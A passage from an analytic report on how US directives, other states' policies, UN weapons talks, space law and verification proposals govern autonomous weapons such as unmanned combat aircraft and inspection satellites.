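The word "any" narrows the exemption. If the same aircraft also had a mode for attacking any hostile fighter in an area, it would need senior review, even if pilots selected every target on most missions. The armed forces cannot avoid the review by describing only the aircraft's usual planned use.

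#### An aircraft that defends itself under supervision

If the aircraft can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for approval, it is an autonomous weapon system because it selects and engages targets itself. It can still be exempt from senior review as a supervised weapon that attacks "materiel targets for defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles". Materiel means military equipment, not people.

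A missile is clearly equipment. A crewed fighter is also equipment, but it has a person inside, and the directive doesn't specify whether the exemption covers it. This matters a great deal in air combat, because the surest way to stop a fighter from launching missiles may be to shoot it down first, though that would also stretch the meaning of "defending".

A weapon that protects a crewed aircraft is exempt only if it provides local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption for protecting unmanned vehicles does not contain those words, so a CCA could have slightly more freedom to defend itself than to defend a crewed aircraft flying beside it.

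Both exemptions require an operator who can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. If the aircraft detects a missile 15 kilometres away closing at 1,000 metres per second, the missile arrives in 15 seconds, which leaves little time to check anything. If jamming cuts the link, the operator cannot intervene. An aircraft designed to keep firing in its own defence after losing contact would be hard to call operator-supervised and would probably need senior review.

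#### An unarmed inspection satellite

The directive does not cover the satellite, because the Department of Defense excludes "unarmed platforms", "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous". The policy therefore does not require a senior official to review the satellite's autonomy, even if its software can decide to approach another country's early-warning satellite. The directive addresses unintended attacks, not manoeuvres that a rival might mistake for an attack. Other US rules may still limit what the satellite does.

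Adding a jammer would turn the satellite into a weapon system. If its software could also choose which satellites to jam, it would be an autonomous weapon system. It might still avoid senior review under the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, so software could jam a satellite that warns of nuclear attack without the three officials having approved the system. A satellite that chose targets for a physical interceptor would need senior review unless it was part of a supervised defence.

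It is unclear whether that last category covers Golden Dome's planned interceptors. The exemption for defending bases allows the weapon to be elsewhere if a network connects the defences. But it also refers to "local defense", which is hard to apply to an interceptor that hits a missile thousands of kilometres from the missile's target.

### The dispute over the American standard

Human Rights Watch's strongest objections are that nobody outside the Pentagon knows what level of judgment the directive considers "appropriate" or who decides, and that the armed forces may build autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve. The group wants to ban those weapons, along with any that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It would allow other autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control.

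It also criticises the wording of the 2023 revision. The Pentagon removed several references to "control" and added six uses of "sufficient confidence", a phrase that does not appear in the 2012 version. A Pentagon official replied that "control" had caused confusion about how it differed from "judgment". The ambiguity was real, but removing the word did not make "appropriate judgment" any clearer.

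The group's objection to the new definition of an "unintended engagement" is weaker. The group worries that the definition covers attacks on the wrong target but not unintended harm from an attack on the right one. The directive's full definition does include unacceptable collateral damage, meaning harm to nearby people or property beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

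The Pentagon defends its flexible rules on the grounds that they can make weapons safer without ruling out useful ones. In *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said the revision would help the United States remain a leader in safety as well as in developing new systems. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, who then ran the office that receives requests for senior review, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Supporters of the revision told Breaking Defense that its flowchart and new working group would help programme managers understand what they had to do.

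There is a good practical argument for this flexibility. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles may not survive if someone must approve each shot, and a rushed approval may do little to prevent mistakes, as the Patriot shootdowns in 2003 showed. But the argument doesn't resolve the complaint that outsiders can't check what level of human judgment the Pentagon has chosen.

Almost none of the record of reviews is public. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review, and in 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether that had changed. The 2019 statement could mean that the United States had built no weapon that needed a review, or that the military services had designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. Even a published yearly count of reviews, approvals and waivers would help show which explanation is right without revealing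 how any weapon works.

Human Rights Watch also points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense. It does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

### What changed in 2026

#### The targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy and, in a report carried by NDTV, described a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the chapter, the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

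The same document states that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and warns staff against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It also states that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the chapter if the Pentagon was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But the statement is too broad if it covers all automated weapons, since some air defences can already fire in an automatic mode.

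The doctrine guides the officers who choose targets. It does not by itself authorise an autonomous weapon, because Directive 3000.09 governs the design and approval of weapons. Under the directive's 2023 text, a system in which AI starts an attack while a human monitors it would still need senior review unless an exemption applied.

#### The order to revise Directive 3000.09

The White House memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also requires a review every year. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but the memorandum does not specify whether the directive should require more or less human judgment over the use of force.

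The memorandum could make the rules stricter because it requires national security AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. Applied literally, this requirement could limit what an aircraft may do after jamming cuts off its communications. But the memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers, and the Pentagon could give that goal more weight.

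No revised directive is known to have appeared by early December 2026. One may still exist, because a lack of news coverage is weaker evidence than an up-to-date official list. A new public version should appear with its date in *DoW Directives*, the Department of War's online list of its directives. Until a new text is public, the three cases above can only rest on the 2023 version.

Some outside experts want the update to cover more than the vehicle that fires. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, although the decision to strike may come from software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many drones. It proposes classifying any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system.

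The proposal addresses a real problem for CCAs. Suppose software in a ground command post chose a target and ordered an aircraft to attack it, and the aircraft obeyed. An official who looked only at the aircraft might classify it as semi-autonomous because the order came from outside. An explicit rule would make this loophole harder to use, although the Pentagon could reply that its dictionary already defines a weapon system broadly enough to include related equipment. Just Security recommends the more modest step of tightening the existing definitions without completely overhauling them.

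#### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Secretary Hegseth announced a new command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for the whole US military. The command is still a proposal, although The Straits Times' headline, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, describes it as already created. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin limited operations by 1 October 2027.

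Sources disagree on how much of this requires congressional approval. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but according to the *National Law Review*, the president can establish one under an existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and Congress might have to approve special powers over budgets and purchasing. The *Review*'s account is more convincing because it names the law and a recent example. Congressional support is uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

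The command's approved mission is to produce and adapt unmanned systems cheaply and quickly. The published wording does not give its commander a role in the senior reviews or change who may authorise an attack, but the command could still affect those decisions indirectly. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over operational testing, so one organisation might be under pressure to deliver weapons quickly while also testing whether they are ready. The 2023 directive gives the Pentagon's director of operational testing a separate role in judging some weapons, and the director's independence would matter more if such a command were created.

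### Other countries' policies

Britain, China and Russia refer to human control or oversight in their published positions, but none clearly requires a person to approve each shot. Australia, which is developing the MQ-28 with Boeing, has not published a detailed operational standard.

| Country | Human role in published policy | Could software choose the targets? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes, usually after senior review |
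| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Possibly, within limits that people set |
| Australia | General principles, with no detailed standard for operations | Unclear |
| China | Human control, with the ability to suspend the weapon | Yes, if people can still suspend it |
| Russia | Human control, in a form that each state chooses | Yes |

British policy uses the word "control", which the United States avoids, but the practical difference may be small. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, quotes a 2024 British military rule that calls for "appropriate human oversight". It also quotes an earlier policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, which describes meaningful human control as coming from "context-appropriate human involvement". That paper allows control through limits set in advance as well as real-time supervision. A British commander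 who restricted an aircraft to certain targets in a certain area might therefore satisfy the policy without approving each attack.

Australia's military AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, including legal reviews of new weapons. It also requires controls proportionate to the risk and adherence to a set of values. An article in The Cove argues that this does not tell a commander what to do when an ally's AI recommends a target and there are 90 seconds to decide. The article says that in practice Australian commanders follow whatever standard the ally has built into its targeting tool. Boeing reported that a human approved the MQ-28's missile shot, but that approval does not establish a rule for war.

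The same article proposes that Australia consider a new legal review whenever engineers update, retrain or replace the model in an AI system that recommends targets. The American rule requires a new senior review only after substantial changes to an approved autonomous weapon. The proposal would cover more small changes, but it could create so many reviews that lawyers would have little time for each.

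China's most detailed public definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is in a working paper it submitted to UN talks in 2022. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without any human control, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, almost none would qualify, because few commanders would want a weapon they could never stop.

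China considers other autonomous weapons acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. A GJ-11 that selected its own targets could meet this standard as long as its operator could call it back. But taken literally, the standard would rule out an aircraft that kept attacking after jamming had cut its link to the operator.

Russia also accepts human control in principle but says each state should decide what form it takes. In its submissions to the talks, Russia mentions limits on targets, time and area, as well as an operator's ability to intervene. A commander could arguably meet that standard by sending an S-70 to a defined area with a list of permitted targets, even if nobody supervised it afterwards.

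Neither China nor Russia is publicly known to have a review procedure as detailed as the one in US Directive 3000.09. Their statements to diplomats are therefore poor evidence of what the software on a GJ-11 or an S-70 is allowed to do. The US procedure gives outsiders much more to examine, though they still can't see which weapons have gone through it.

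## International law and the talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but armed forces that use them must still follow the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. This law applies whether software or a person fires a missile. Since 2014 governments have been discussing at the United Nations in Geneva whether autonomous weapons need rules of their own. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be binding.

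### What the law already requires

Four existing rules matter most here:

- Distinction: attackers may aim at combatants and military objectives, but not at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to check the target, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.
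- Weapons review: a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest version of these rules. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, but the first three rules still bind them as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as law. Both countries can dispute the details. Whether custom also requires weapons reviews is less settled, but the United States carries them out under its own policy.

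None of the four rules requires a person to approve each shot. But the duties fall on people and states, not on machines, so a commander who sends out an aircraft that picks its own targets must know enough about what it will attack, and what else will be nearby, to judge in advance whether the attacks will be lawful. That judgment is much easier to make in some places than in others.

### Two attacks under the same rules

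Suppose a commander orders a CCA to shoot down enemy bombers over open sea, 200 kilometres from the coast. A bomber is a military objective by nature, so it will still be one when the missile arrives. Proportionality is usually easy to judge because there are few civilians below. (The law does protect a pilot who has baled out of a damaged aircraft, so the software must not treat a parachute as a target.)

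The main danger is attacking the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. A commander can reduce this risk before take-off by restricting the mission to a short period and an area without air routes. Limits like these might provide enough control even if nobody reviews individual shots.

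A lorry carrying ammunition through a town is a military objective only because of its current use. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the similar example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike.

If such vehicles stay in military use for two hours on average, and are equally likely to stop at any moment, the chance that one is still a lawful target after *t* hours is *e* to the power −*t*/2. That is 78 per cent after half an hour and 37 per cent after two hours. The order goes out of date even if the software recognises the right lorry perfectly. (The two hours are invented for illustration.)

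The number of people near the lorry can change even faster, for example when a school day ends. Someone has to weigh their safety against the value of destroying the ammunition, and that value also changes if the battle moves elsewhere.

| | Bombers over the open sea | Lorry in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is a target | Its nature | Its current use |
| Likeliest serious mistake | Attacking an airliner | Attacking after the lorry has returned to civilian use, or with too many people nearby |
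| How long an order stays sound | Perhaps hours, if civilian aircraft stay away | Perhaps minutes |
| Control that might be enough | Limits on area, time and type of target | A person checks the scene just before the attack and can still cancel it |

The supervision an attack needs depends on how many civilians it could affect and how quickly the facts can change, so the sea is not always an easier case than land. An attack on bombers beneath a busy air route, for example, could need more supervision than an attack on tanks in an empty desert.

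### What the experts' text contains

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

A group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 to write the "elements" of a possible instrument, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. His account appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. He says the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The last session ran into the early hours of 5 September, but he had proposed stopping the clock so that it would officially still count as 4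 September.

#### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target beforehand, so an order to attack any hostile fighter inside a circle doesn't take an aircraft out of the category.

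The experts revised this paragraph before adopting it. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said on the last day that the group understood the new wording to mean that "is capable of" governed the whole paragraph and that a system's intended purpose and primary function did not matter. He also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have selected and a class of targets from which the system chooses. The system clearly stays in the category only in the second case. The Pentagon draws almost the same line, so the text has the same difficulty with a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

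The emphasis on capability could greatly affect CCAs. The US category of semi-autonomous weapons depends instead on which targets designers *intend* a weapon to engage. Under the chair's reading, an aircraft whose software could choose targets might be a lethal autonomous weapon even if the Air Force never let it do so. It is unclear whether a disabled function counts as a capability. If a function that an update could add counted, the category would include a great many armed drones.

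#### Prohibitions and human control

The December draft would prohibit the use of some weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibited weapons include those that are inherently indiscriminate and those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. These bans mostly restate existing law, but the second could still matter for a learned combat agent. If its developers cannot predict what it will attack in an unfamiliar situation, a commander would struggle to show that the attack was lawful.

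For other autonomous weapons, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal questions;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during the mission;
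- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

A CCA with orders to attack hostile fighters inside a circle for ten minutes, using at most two missiles, could meet all of these conditions. It could do so even if jamming cut its link, because a timer could end the attack. An open-ended order to protect a tanker would probably not meet the second condition. "Control" therefore does not have to mean that a person approves each shot, though ten minutes might be far too long over a town. The draft does not make clear who decides what is appropriate, which is also the main weakness of the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

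The draft also calls for realistic testing, measures against automation bias, and a new legal review after any change that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. CCA software would probably need frequent legal reviews if the Air Force updates its tactics as often as it hopes.

#### What changed before adoption

The final text is weaker than many governments wanted. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the exchange, in which Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion.

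Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further provisions that were removed or narrowed, and attributes the changes to states including Russia and the United States. The final version drops references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to humanitarian law rather than all international law, which would leave out police use in peacetime. The group still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiations because it affirms the need for human control and judgment.

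Dropping the word "explainable" may matter most for learned software. A behaviour tree can easily meet a requirement to be explainable, but there may be almost no way to tell why a neural network selected a target. A strict requirement could have ruled out some useful systems, since people can test a network's behaviour without being able to explain it. Dropping reliability and predictability as well is harder to defend, because a commander needs both to judge an attack in advance.

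Türkiye, whose company Baykar makes the Kizilelma, joined the consensus with reservations. Its delegate said the text did not require constant direct human control and did not rule out autonomous self-protection within parameters authorised by a person. A state can evidently endorse the text while planning to let an aircraft defend itself without a person approving each action.

The Red Cross wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The second rule would allow an attack on a bomber but not on a lorry. It would exclude some clearly lawful targets, including some lorries full of ammunition, but a commander could apply it before launch without predicting how someone will be using a vehicle an hour later.

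### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 CCW parties. Those 70 make up 55 per cent of the parties, but decisions require consensus.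 Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries at the conference supported binding rules.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding treaty, and the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, citing The Guardian, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding text, and that China and Iran were open to a protocol.

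*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the final night. The most ambitious proposals were for a binding protocol. By about two in the morning, the text was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the first had become "elaborate" and the second had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Yeni Şafak reports that the conference's president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, also said some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate".

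According to Anews, the result on 21 November was a two-year mandate for the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol.

The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate called for a convention. The CCW's mandate does not specify whether the result should be binding, and any party can still prevent a binding result.

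Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear negotiating mandate and that states had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts' task has moved from formulating elements of a possible instrument to elaborating the instrument itself, but governments have not agreed on what it must do.

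Accounts differ on who was responsible. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, while diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately delayed the talks and the Americans had looked for a compromise. Both accounts can be true, since a delegation can oppose a treaty and still want the conference to end with an agreement.

#### Is the existing law enough?

Russia and the United States argue that existing international law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons, according to ThePrint. Russia has added that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians. More accurate targeting could do that, and existing law already forbids the worst uses of these weapons.

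Austria replied at the preparatory meeting in September that, without common rules, each state will apply its own interpretation. The two attacks above partly support both arguments. Existing law is fairly clear about bombers over an empty sea and a lorry beside a school. It is much less clear about a fight near an air route, where one state may consider a ten-minute order reasonable and another may insist on approving each shot. New rules would help most in cases like this, but only if they were more specific than "context-appropriate".

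Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No single opponent could then block the text. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and several of the countries building unmanned combat aircraft would probably stay out.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by vote, so its resolutions show where states stand more clearly than a consensus text does, but they are not binding. The December 2025 results come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2026 vote took place in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and sends its texts to the full Assembly for a second vote.

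| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI in the military and international security | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| December 2025 | Human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| December 2025 | Preventing an arms race in outer space | 177 | 2 | 1 |
| October 2026 (First Committee) | Negotiating rules on autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 |

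The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the October 2026 text, and China was among those that abstained. A First Committee resolution on the same subject received 156 votes in 2025, but it called only for work "with a view to future negotiation".

The Red Cross describes the resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", so a government could vote for it while hoping for a non-binding agreement rather than a treaty. This probably explains much of the gap between the 163 votes for the resolution in October and the roughly 100 countries that backed binding rules in November.

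The vote on nuclear command was much more divided. Six of the nine opponents have, or almost certainly have, nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. But a vote against the resolution is poor evidence that a state wants machines to control its nuclear weapons, since the American and Chinese presidents had agreed in 2024 that people should keep that control.

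### Weapons and accidents in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main source of space law. Article IV forbids states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It does not forbid conventional weapons there, so it allows Golden Dome's planned interceptors and, if they are conventional, the weapons that the United States announced in September 2026. States may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes.

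Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and keep under "continuing supervision". The United States would therefore be responsible for a manoeuvre by True Anomaly's Jackal, even though a company built the spacecraft and even if software planned the manoeuvre. A licence with regular checks could satisfy the duty of supervision, which does not require someone to watch every engine burn.

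Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" to one another's interests. A state that has reason to believe its planned activity could cause harmful interference must consult the others first. The treaty sets no minimum distance between satellites and does not define harmful interference. Autonomy makes consultation harder, because a state can't consult others in advance about a specific approach that its satellite starts on its own an hour later. It would have to consult them before switching the function on, about all the approaches the satellite might make.

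#### Who pays for a collision

The 1972 Liability Convention has different rules for damage on Earth and in space. If a spacecraft causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if it was not at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. If a spacecraft damages another in orbit, its launching state is liable only if the damage was the fault of that state or of people for whom it is responsible.

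The convention does not define fault. If DART had hit another country's satellite in 2005 instead of an American one, that country could have pointed to the poorly tested software change and the lack of a command link. Fault would be harder to prove if a satellite's neural network had passed every reasonable test before making a bad burn. Software is not a person, so the victim would have to show that the people who designed, tested or operated the satellite had been careless. The other state would hold most of the evidence. The victim could also argue that it is careless to send a satellite close to others when nobody can stop it, but no court has settled that question.

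#### Does "lethal" cover a satellite?

The CCW's December draft on lethal autonomous weapons covers a weapon even when someone uses it only to damage or destroy objects. It could therefore apply to a weapon that disables an uncrewed satellite without killing anyone. It is less clear whether the draft covers a jammer that could never kill anyone directly, and the draft leaves room to exclude "certain types of systems" later.

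If the rules do apply, the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit would be especially relevant to weapons that create debris. When China destroyed its own satellite in 2007, nobody could control where the fragments went. An attacker would also have to consider the civilians who depend on a satellite for navigation or communications.

A bigger gap is that the text concerns weapons used in armed conflict. An unarmed satellite that approaches an early-warning satellite in peacetime could cause a crisis, but the text would not cover it. The Outer Space Treaty would still require due regard and perhaps consultation, but governments can disagree about both.

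#### The UN talks on space

The 2025 vote on preventing an arms race in space was almost unanimous, with only the United States and Israel against. States agree much less about how to prevent one. Russia and China proposed a treaty banning weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The United States objected that nobody could verify compliance and that the treaty would not stop states from building ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which China had already tested. Western governments have generally preferred rules on behaviour. In 2022, for example, the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and the General Assembly called on other states to do the same.

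The Assembly has since combined the two approaches in one working group, which is due to meet until 2028 and has not produced a treaty. A treaty based on either approach would not be mainly about autonomy. A ban on weapons would apply equally to weapons steered by a person, and a limit on close approaches would apply whether controllers or software chose the path. This helps enforcement, because tracking can show where a satellite went but not whether a person or software chose its path.

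### Can anyone verify a limit on software?

Arms control has usually dealt with objects that inspectors can count. If a state owned 500 aircraft and had secretly fitted 25 of them with a forbidden missile, inspectors who examined 30 at random would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one of the missiles. If the state had installed forbidden software instead, it could remove the software before the inspection and reinstall it afterwards, and the chance of detection could fall to zero.

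The CCW draft does not address this problem and relies on states to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. That may improve the behaviour of a state that wants to comply, but it gives rival states little reason to believe that the state is complying.

#### Inspecting the program

Inspectors could read the software, but states are unlikely to let them. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the experts' report should require it to share source code or training data. Even with access, inspectors could not tell from a neural network's weights when the weapon would fire.

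A state could reveal less by registering a hash, a short number calculated from the entire program. Even a small change to the program produces a different hash, so inspectors could check that an aircraft carried the registered version without reading the code. They would need trusted equipment to calculate the hash, since altered software could report the old number, and they would have to repeat the check after every update. A matching hash would not show that the program obeyed the rules, only that it had not changed.

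#### Watching it in tests

A state could instead use tests to demonstrate that an aircraft never fires without permission. Many tests without a violation would suggest that accidental violations are rare in similar conditions, but they would be nearly useless against deliberate cheating. The state could program the aircraft to fire without permission only after receiving a secret code, and ordinary tests would not reveal this, however many were run.

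#### Putting the limit in hardware

A physical lock on weapon release would be easier to inspect than software. The lock could be a separate circuit that blocks release until it receives an encrypted authorisation from a human operator's control station. The United States has long used coded locks on nuclear weapons, though to prevent unauthorised use rather than to reassure inspectors. Removing such a lock from hundreds of aircraft would take longer than changing their software and might leave physical evidence.

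But the lock could verify only that an authorisation had arrived, not that a person had considered it. Software at the control station could send the codes automatically, or a commander could authorise every shot for the next six hours. If the aircraft had to defend itself after losing its link, the lock would also need an exception, which a state could abuse. Designers could make each authorisation expire after a few minutes and cover only one missile, which would make abuse harder but leave the aircraft more vulnerable to jamming.

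#### Checking what happened afterwards

The encrypted records that Altmann and Sauer propose would be most useful after a suspected violation. Investigators could compare the times of approval and launch and check whether the operator had received the relevant sensor data. The state that owned the aircraft could still destroy or forge the records, though forgery would be harder if the state had to deposit a hash of them with an international organisation soon after each flight.

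Outside observers could sometimes find evidence that software chose a target, even without help from the aircraft's owner. If an aircraft attacked a target that appeared only after jamming had cut all the aircraft's links, software probably chose the target. But the observers would have to be confident that the jamming had worked and that nobody had authorised the attack beforehand.

No combination of these methods would let one state confirm, during a crisis, that another's aircraft still needed human permission to fire. States could more easily check limits on where the aircraft fly, how many there are and how close satellites come to one another, because radar and satellite images can reveal violations without access to the software. An agreement based on such limits would leave human control over firing unverified, but it could keep many of the aircraft and satellites further apart.
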